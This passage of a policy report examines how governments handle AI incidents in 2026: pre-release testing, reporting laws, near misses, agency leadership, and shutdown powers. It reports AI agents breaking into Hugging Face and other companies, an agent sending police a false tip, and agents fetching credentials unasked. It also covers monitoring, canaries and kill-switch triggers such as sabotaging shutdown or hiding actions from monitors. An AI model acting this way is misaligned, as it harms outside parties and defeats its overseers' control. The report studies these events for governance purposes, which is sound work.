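The work continued as Project DROMOS. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the project covered 18 departments and that the government is adding £24 million to expand it. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary papers for a total of 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories across two pilots. That total probably includes the first 407.

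The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

Chris Nesbitt-Smith, an outside researcher at the security company ControlPlane, used ordinary commercial versions of Claude to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies, and found problems in two-thirds of them. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes the worst example. The Planning Inspectorate, which rules on planning disputes, had left a working Microsoft credential on a public website for 18 months without noticing. Anyone who found it could have read and changed all of the organisation's files. The inspectorate says that it noticed the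 researcher's activity at once, fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report and confirmed that nobody had stolen any data.

### Testing models before release

A government can test a model before its release to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. Under the American order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners can then look for flaws in their own systems before the public gets the model.

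Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and calls the shorter period a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. It adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. That leaves room for favouritism, since early access to a powerful model is valuable.

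The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval. Agencies therefore can't use that section to create a licence, but the clause doesn't limit any powers they have under other laws. Gold reports that by mid-July the White House had already used export controls to block a release by Anthropic, a restriction it later lifted, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) therefore calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

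Officials said in August that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote that it was unclear which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. There are good reasons to classify the tests, which might show attackers what to try. It is harder to see why the rules of a voluntary scheme should be secret, especially if a company might face export controls for ignoring them.

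Early access also depends on a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the 30 days might never have begun. The tests measure how well a model can hack, but the summer's incidents also depended on whether it would hack without permission.

Britain's AI Security Institute shares more of what it learns. In April it tested Claude Mythos and found it substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. It also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, when they had recently been doubling every eight. Liz Kendall, a government minister, passed both findings on to business leaders in an open letter, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The institute's access to models depends on developers and on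 the US government, which had blocked foreign testers from some models. By October the institute was testing models again, including Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos to about 50 organisations, and it raised that number to about 200 in June. This head start helps only if the organisations can fix the flaws they find in time. A month's notice would be too short for most repairs at Britain's old pace of 50 days per flaw, but it would be quite useful if each repair took eight days.

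### Helping developers protect themselves

Governments have done less to protect AI developers. Britain published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in early 2025, intended as the basis of a European technical standard. The NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* (2025) predicts that developers will "almost certainly" put the speed of building new systems ahead of their security.

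None of the tasks in the American order concerns how well developers guard their weights, although the order opens with a commitment to protect the country's inventions from theft. It requires safeguards only for the models that developers share with the government. The guidance from NIST and its partners is voluntary for American developers.

The European Union legally requires developers of some AI models to secure them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover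 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not define "adequate". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a little more specific. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to withstand, and the list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, so a developer could meet this minimum and still be unable to stop the intelligence services most likely to want its weights. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

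China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and mostly concerns the content that models generate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard covers both. Under the standard, developers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, including political content that the government forbids. They must also watch for malicious inputs and check the software they build on for flaws. These rules could stop some crude data poisoning, but 250 well-made documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues tested would easily stay under the 5 per cent limit. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Chinese regulators assess public AI services against similar requirements.

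### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

Horne's main argument in the Annual Review is that AI has exposed weaknesses that organisations should have fixed years ago. The NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents, but never in a way that created a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of a genuine account, a flaw in a public-facing application, or a flaw in a remote access service.

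For example, if Surace's account is right, Taiwan's government could have prevented the attack there by requiring a login on one interface and using passwords that nobody could guess from an employee's identifier. Canada's government likewise said that many of the techniques and flaws involved in such attacks are well known, but that AI gives organisations less time to respond.

Many security companies think defenders must work differently because they have so little time. One executive who discussed the Taiwan attack with SC Media said AI had cut the time needed to scout a target from days to minutes, so people can no longer sort through weaknesses before an attacker uses them. He wants automated defences, which companies like his sell, but the NCSC agrees with much of his argument. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the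 agency accepts that finding and patching flaws by hand can't keep up, and says attackers will soon be able to run whole intrusions without human help.

The agency has responded with Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build automated defences for the whole country. "Red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in a network while "blue" agents defended it, and the organisation that owns the network would control both. The NCSC would provide the shared platform and data, and private companies and open-source developers would build the agents. Much of this is still an aspiration. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that, of the six functions the plan requires, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not, and that the agency admits parts of the plan need significant research.

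Automated defences can also do harm. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports Cyber Shield, but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in a hospital or a factory the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. The Canadian government took some of its websites offline as a precaution while it installed patches, which was inconvenient but easy to reverse. An automated system that cut off a hospital's patient records could injure people before anyone restored access.

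The NCSC's finding has limits too. It covers only incidents that somebody noticed in the year to August 2026, before the autumn's attacks. It also fits some recent events poorly. In the autumn, several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on. Even well-run organisations had those flaws, and they could not have patched them earlier because nobody knew about them.

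Still, the basics should come first. They would probably have stopped the attack on Taiwan, whereas even Britain's improved repair time of eight days is twice as long as that attack lasted. Automation is most useful against threats the basics don't stop. Agencies could start by automating actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking a suspicious login, and leave riskier decisions to people.

Either approach will be hardest for organisations with old equipment and little money. According to the UK government's plan, about 28 per cent of its systems are outdated, and some of these can't be patched. The NCSC expects well-funded organisations to gain the most from AI defences, which would make the others easier targets by comparison.

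## How does a government learn of an AI incident, and who takes charge?

OpenAI voluntarily told the public about the break-in at Hugging Face. No US federal law required the company to report it to anyone. A month earlier, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had introduced a bill that would create such a duty. Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

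A government can also learn of an incident from the victim, from an employee of the developer or from its own monitoring. None of these worked in Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a health portal in June and the government did not find out until September. Developers keep the records of what their agents did, so most of the new rules call for them to report incidents.

### Who has to report what

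California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal and British rules are still proposals.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Yes, since January 2026 |
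| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, graded by harm | The same bodies | 2 to 15 days | Yes, but voluntary |
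| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department selects | Attempts to escape control, theft of weights, dangerous abilities, some near misses | Commerce Department | 7 days | No, a bill |
| US FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, mostly without any need for harm | A new Commerce Department official | 72 hours | No, a bill |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, IT suppliers | Significant cyber incidents | Regulator and NCSC | 24 hours, full report in 72 | No, a bill |
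| UK amendment of 19 October | Companies under investigation | Incidents caused by losing control of an AI agent | The government | When asked | No, part of the same bill |

California's 24-hour limit applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese rules with Western ones. The law's definition of a critical safety incident nearly always requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so California could have demanded a report only on the ground of deception, and OpenAI's lawyers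 could have disputed almost every part of that claim.

The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay" that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report. It is unclear how far these duties apply to a prototype that its developer never meant to sell in Europe, like the one that caused most of the damage in July.

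Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers much more. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would require a developer to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. The developer would also have to report some dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, even if nobody had used them. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to warn ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any imminent or continuing danger.

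The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and Congress has not passed it. The department would have up to 180 days after the bill became law to decide which developers and models it covers. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, developers might not have to report anything until June 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow only 72 hours for a report. An earlier version allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong. Three of the bill's four triggers for a report require no harm, so it would cover events that California's law does not. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules, as Rep. Trahan's office explains in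 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by announcing that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. Congress has not backed the demand with a law, so it is hard to know what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

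### Britain's power to investigate

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began as an update to older rules for services such as hospitals and utilities, and its first version contained little about AI. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the bill would require an organisation to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and to send a report within 72 hours.

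The UK government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October 2026. The aim is to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent (Miller, *Cyber security*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) adds that officials could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with penalties for those that refuse.

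These powers could reach developers abroad. If a British energy company relies on an American model, the model's developer could count as one of the company's critical suppliers. Smith fears that this will make foreign companies slower to release models in Britain, and cites research by the think tank GovAI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Such delays do happen, but a power to investigate after an accident gives a developer less reason to hold back a model than a requirement to get approval first. Smith has a stronger case that the clause received too little scrutiny, because the government introduced it at the last stage where members could make substantial changes and expected them to consider it within about a week.

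A week before the amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned that incident reporting might bind only the operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not the AI companies (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The amendment partly addresses this, since investigators could question a developer, but someone would first have to tell them about the incident. If an agent entered a British health portal as quietly as OpenAI's entered the Australian one, the operator's 24 hours to report it would not begin until the developer contacted the operator.

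MPs debated the bill in November. Miller reports that Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. The details will come in later regulations, after a consultation with industry.

### The July dates under a seven-day and a 15-day deadline

If OpenAI had been under a seven-day reporting rule like the one in Moran's bill, or a 15-day rule like California's, and its incident had qualified as reportable, the outcome would have depended on which event started the reporting period.

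| Clock starts | What OpenAI knew by then | Seven days end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test were scanning its internal network | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Intruders from the test controlled its package service | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had used Hugging Face credentials | 27 July | 4 August |

The agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. If the reporting period starts on 20 July, both deadlines fall after the announcement, as would the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. If it starts on 5 July, the seven-day report is due on 12 July, during the break-in. If it starts with the alarm of 27 June, the report is due on 4 July, a week before the agents reached Hugging Face.

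Cutting the deadline from 15 days to seven brings the report forward by eight days, while counting from 27 June instead of 20 July brings it forward by 23. Lawmakers have argued mostly about the number of days, but they would gain more by specifying which early signs a developer must report.

A report made on 12 July would not have mentioned Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. Hugging Face published its own account on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. An official who had read both could still have suggested that the two companies compare their findings, and they might have found the connection four days sooner.

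It is arguable whether Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report what it found on 5 July. The bill covers a model that gets into systems without authority, but exempts behaviour that a developer sees only because it ran a test designed to elicit it, provided the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act if it were. OpenAI designed its test to make models attack software, but not to make them attack the company's own package service, so the exemption probably would not apply.

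### Incidents that nobody notices

Most of these reporting periods start when someone becomes aware of the incident. That is fair, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it gives a company that monitors its agents poorly more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to tell the agency. A seven-day reporting deadline would have shortened the second delay by 23 days, but the agency would still have learned of the intrusion two months after it happened.

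AI companies can take months to detect or confirm an incident. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect this for 72 days, according to TechRadar, and told the police in early October. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into an outside system in May.

These delays matter because there are many incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argues in Infosecurity Magazine that a reporting duty will have no effect unless companies can also monitor their agents in real time. Her company sells security software, but the delays support her argument.

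The October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies says operators should write down what each agent may do and where it may go, so that monitoring tools can check its actions against that record. Operators can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires, and treat any use of one as a sign that an agent has gone beyond its limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have people and AI systems try to fool the monitors before relying on them. These practices are voluntary. A law could make them compulsory, or could set the reporting deadline to run from when a competent developer should have noticed an incident, though the developer and the regulator would then argue about what competence requires.

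### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. The reports are useful because accidents are rare and near misses are common, so an investigator who studies only accidents has little evidence.

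Hoefer makes the same argument for AI, saying that a collection of reports would show which controls fail repeatedly and which ones catch the failures, and would separate behaviour that looks alarming in tests from behaviour that leads to harm. There is already some evidence that companies learn from each other's disclosures. After OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into three outside companies since April, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office recounts in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

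The definition in the federal guidance covers any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Moran's bill is stricter and would require a report only if serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer's own safeguards did not help prevent it. The malicious code from the British hacking exercise in July illustrates the second condition, since only a maintainer's refusal kept it out of a public software project.

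The bill's version keeps the number of reports manageable. A developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once, and if it had to report every blocked attempt to get round a rule, officials could not read them all. But under the bill's version, the government would hear only about failures and would not learn which safeguards work. It could instead require developers to report each case in which only luck prevented harm, and to send a regular summary of the attempts that safeguards stopped. Similarly, California already requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

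Companies have good reason to dislike reporting incidents, because a candid report tells plaintiffs and prosecutors what failed, who knew and when. Moran's bill would therefore forbid anyone to use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it. Victims could still sue using evidence from other sources, and agencies could still use the information in the report to deal with a danger.

The same protection would prevent any federal, state or local government from using a report to regulate the developer. An agency that learned from a report that a company's sandboxes were inadequate could act to prevent a particular danger, but it might have to find independent evidence before it imposed lasting rules on the company. This protection seems too generous to developers. Aviation regulators don't normally punish a pilot over a confidential report, but they can change the rules for everyone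 after reading enough of these reports.

British rules on near misses are less developed. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that reports under the cyber bill should state whether an AI system had failed in a way the sector had not seen before, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that by October the government had only promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Miller writes that under the bill as MPs debated it in November, any reporting of near misses would be voluntary.

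Miller gives an example from HelmGuard, where he works. One of its AI agents tried, without being asked, to fetch secret credentials from a live system, and the company's defences stopped it. Such actions were buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. HelmGuard found out because it had started monitoring its own agents.

### Who leads in the United States

Under President Obama's 2016 directive, the FBI investigates and CISA helps the victim. This division of labour suits the theft of a model or an attack on an AI system fairly well, but it suits misbehaviour by an AI system less well. If an agent breaks its developer's rules inside a laboratory, the FBI has no intruder to pursue, and there may be no victim for CISA to help.

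The directive also calls for a special coordinating group when an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety. To apply this test to a misbehaving AI system, someone must judge what the system is likely to do next, even if it has so far done nothing worse than scan its developer's network.

A developer could report such an incident to several federal agencies today. Federal guidance asks developers to share the details voluntarily with NIST's centre for advanced AI and a security centre at the NSA, and to send CISA whatever cybersecurity law requires. Emil Michael is designing a separate process at the Department of War. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers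 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The number of agencies is a problem because none of them is clearly responsible for combining what the others know. In July, Hugging Face went to the FBI. If OpenAI had sent a report to the Commerce Department at the same time, each agency would have known only part of what happened. Moran's bill would allow the department to share reports with law enforcement but not require it to.

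CISA's draft national response plan from December 2024 is meant to settle general questions of coordination. CISA describes it as a flexible structure rather than a step-by-step manual, since every incident is different. The plan's four lines of effort could cover an AI incident that looks like a cyberattack, but they don't make clear who would decide that a developer's internal problem had become a national one.

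### Who leads in Britain

In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the culture and digital department (DCMS) would develop ways to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. They will look at how to contain such incidents and support the people affected, according to Professional Security. The combination makes sense because the institute knows how frontier models behave, and the NCSC knows how to deal with a break-in and whom to call at a power company.

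The institute will also be preparing for a kind of incident it has caused itself. In July, its own test led to unauthorised actions against real people. That experience may be useful, but another body should probably investigate the next such incident.

The institute has no statutory powers. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would give it some. Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and leaves out much of the economy. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government has rejected a single regulator. Responsibility has already moved once this year, when DCMS took over the bill because the department that wrote it no longer exists.

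On 18 November a committee of MPs published its own list of gaps in British AI law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. If a company notices an incident and decides to keep it quiet, the government may learn of it only from an employee who can safely report it.

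### Preparing for a loss of control

The incidents of 2026 ended when a developer or tester switched its agents off. A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had examined what governments should do about more serious cases. It defines a loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results.

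Researchers have found problems at each stage of the response. Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers' safety policies set no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are necessary but may not contain a capable system, particularly if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

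Their recommendations divide the work roughly as follows.

| Stage | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Develop better and more standardised tests | Agree on a definition and criteria; keep track of large computing resources |
| Escalating | Write clear rules for raising the alarm, and practise them | Consider mandatory reporting; give employees a safe way to disclose problems |
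| Containing | Prepare measures that are fast and flexible | Strengthen the security of weights and training methods |

OpenAI's experience supports the recommendation on escalation best, because the alarm of 27 June worked but staff had no clear rule for responding to it. A rule they had practised might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and would have cost far less than a new monitoring system.

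Tracking computing resources is harder. A system that escaped with its own weights would need powerful chips to run on, so a government that knew where the large clusters were could narrow its search. But the agents in July stayed on OpenAI's servers and sent commands outwards, so an inventory of chips would have shown nothing unusual.

The recommendations address governments in general, so each country that adopts them still has to choose who leads. That choice affects how quickly anyone acts, because a developer's employee who discovers a serious problem, possibly on a weekend, needs a single number to call.

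### China's emergency system

China has gone further than other major powers in treating AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its national emergency plan, published in February 2025, listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

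Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied this scheme to generative AI services. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. They recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

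Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose an addition to the first two phases. Regulators would require every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, a document in which the company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach particular levels of danger. The developer would test its models at set intervals. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would have to apply the safeguards it had promised for that level. The test results would also give the government an early warning.

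One paper compares preventing AI incidents to building codes that stop fires from starting, as opposed to fire escapes. According to the paper, China's existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, so the country has an established emergency system but has done little to prepare it for an AI catastrophe. Leading Chinese companies have promised to test their models before release, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, without publishing the results.

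The proposal's advantage is that it uses a system that already exists. Chinese officials have practised the four phases in floods and epidemics, and would not have to decide in the middle of a crisis which level of government does what. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI knew that its prototype was good at hacking, which the test was measuring, but did not realise that the agents would use that ability on outside companies. A safety policy would have helped in July only if it had required much stronger containment before the test began.

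China sets much shorter deadlines than Western AI laws for reporting an AI incident that is also a cyberattack. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. A company that reports within an hour will know very little about the incident, but officials can start warning others while it investigates.

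### What governments have practised

CISA ran its first AI exercise in June 2024. It was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario without touching real computers. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours working through an attack on an AI system and deciding how they would cooperate (AppSec Adventures, *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise*, 2025). A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, covered an attack on an AI system in the financial sector.

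CISA used the lessons to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The main lesson was that companies need to know before an incident what to tell the government and what the government will do with that information. The playbook therefore gives companies that choose to participate checklists of what to send, and explains how CISA will analyse and share it.

Both exercises assumed a human attacker, and the playbook excludes wider questions of AI safety. The exercises did not prepare anyone for a developer discovering that its own agents were attacking outside parties. A more useful exercise now would give one team OpenAI's alarm from 27 June and another team Hugging Face's logs, and measure how long they took to realise they had the same problem.

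According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to set up a community of people who manage AI incidents, which could run more exercises. NIST is also considering splitting its main guide to incident response in two, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and a possible second part on misuse and malfunctions. The October guidance calls for developers to hold their own drills and score incidents by severity.

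### Which governments have a plan

No major government has published a full plan for an emergency in which an AI system is out of control.

China comes closest, because its national emergency plan mentions AI security and its guidelines set out how AI services should respond to an incident. But the guidelines are not binding, and they deal mainly with security breaches and harmful content.

The United States has a general plan for cyber incidents, as well as CISA's playbook and the October guidance for developers. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more planning in case AI systems failed and disrupted critical services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST regards the October guidance as progress towards that goal. The guidance describes what a developer should do but does not name the official who would take over if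 the developer failed.

The EU can require reports from developers and has a general plan for large cyber crises, but neither it nor Britain has published a plan specifically for an AI emergency. The work by the NCSC and the AI Security Institute had no public timetable when Narayan announced it, and the wider National Cyber Action Plan was due "soon".

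## Can a government order an AI system to be switched off?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law designed for ordering an AI company to switch off a dangerous model. Officials in both countries could stretch older laws to do it, as the US government did in June 2026. An American bill would create a specific shutdown order for AI, but it might not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The British government has rejected a similar proposal.

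### What officials could use today

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to close wire communication facilities in wartime or when the president proclaims a threat of war. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the section covers the internet. A data centre that runs a model is not obviously a communications facility, and a model that misbehaves in peacetime does not amount to a threat of war.

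The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, provided the emergency comes largely from abroad. The president might use it against a dangerous Chinese model that American companies were using. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based partly on this law to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The law is poorly suited to restricting a model made by an American company.

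A federal court can order a company to stop breaking the law, but prosecutors would first have to identify the law it was breaking. The main computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and a developer whose AI agent broke in without being asked to may not have acted knowingly or intentionally.

Britain's broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security, ministers can make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, for example to ban an activity or seize property. They could probably close a data centre this way. But they can use the power only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them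 is three months. The government did not use this power even during the Covid pandemic.

The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister order the regulator Ofcom to suspend a communications provider to protect public safety or national security. An AI company whose system answers questions over somebody else's network is probably not such a provider.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, warned in September that British security services and regulators had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to compel a shutdown, according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. He is right that Britain lacks a specific, agile mechanism. Ministers would have to rely on emergency regulations written during the crisis, which no data centre would have practised following.

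### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose them quickly by sending a letter to a single company, as it did in 2022 to restrict exports of Nvidia's best chips.

In June 2026 the department used them on Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the models were so good at hacking. Accounts differ on how far the department went. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the office of Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, says the department had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The Labour MP Chi Onwurah told the House of Commons on 16 June that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security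 and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Both descriptions could be accurate. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign student in Ohio as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses is not enough to comply. A company that doesn't know its customers' citizenship may have to cut them all off.

The government had lifted the restriction by mid-July. The episode showed that it can take a frontier model away from customers without new legislation, but export control law is poorly suited to this. The Commerce Department had long held that letting someone use software on a remote server is not usually an export, since the software stays where it is. Congress also exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review, so a company has little chance of overturning a bad one.

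Export controls would be even less useful against a misbehaving model inside its developer's own network. OpenAI could have kept running its prototype in July without exporting anything, as long as the staff with access to it were American.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to stop a model. Congress has not passed it.

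As drafted, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that operates a covered model, or a product built on one, and offers that technology to others, for example through a website or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have together taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered model is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

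The threshold measures computing power in dollars, so as computing gets cheaper, a developer can use more of it before reaching $100 million. The EU's threshold is a fixed number of operations. A company that publishes its weights and sells no hosted service also seems to fall outside the bill. CISA could close both gaps when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

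The secretary could give an order only after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred.

| Trigger | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down | An agent disables the program that would stop it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | An agent crashes a payment network |
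| A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system | An agent deletes the log of what it did |
| Loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | An agent rewrites its own safety restrictions |

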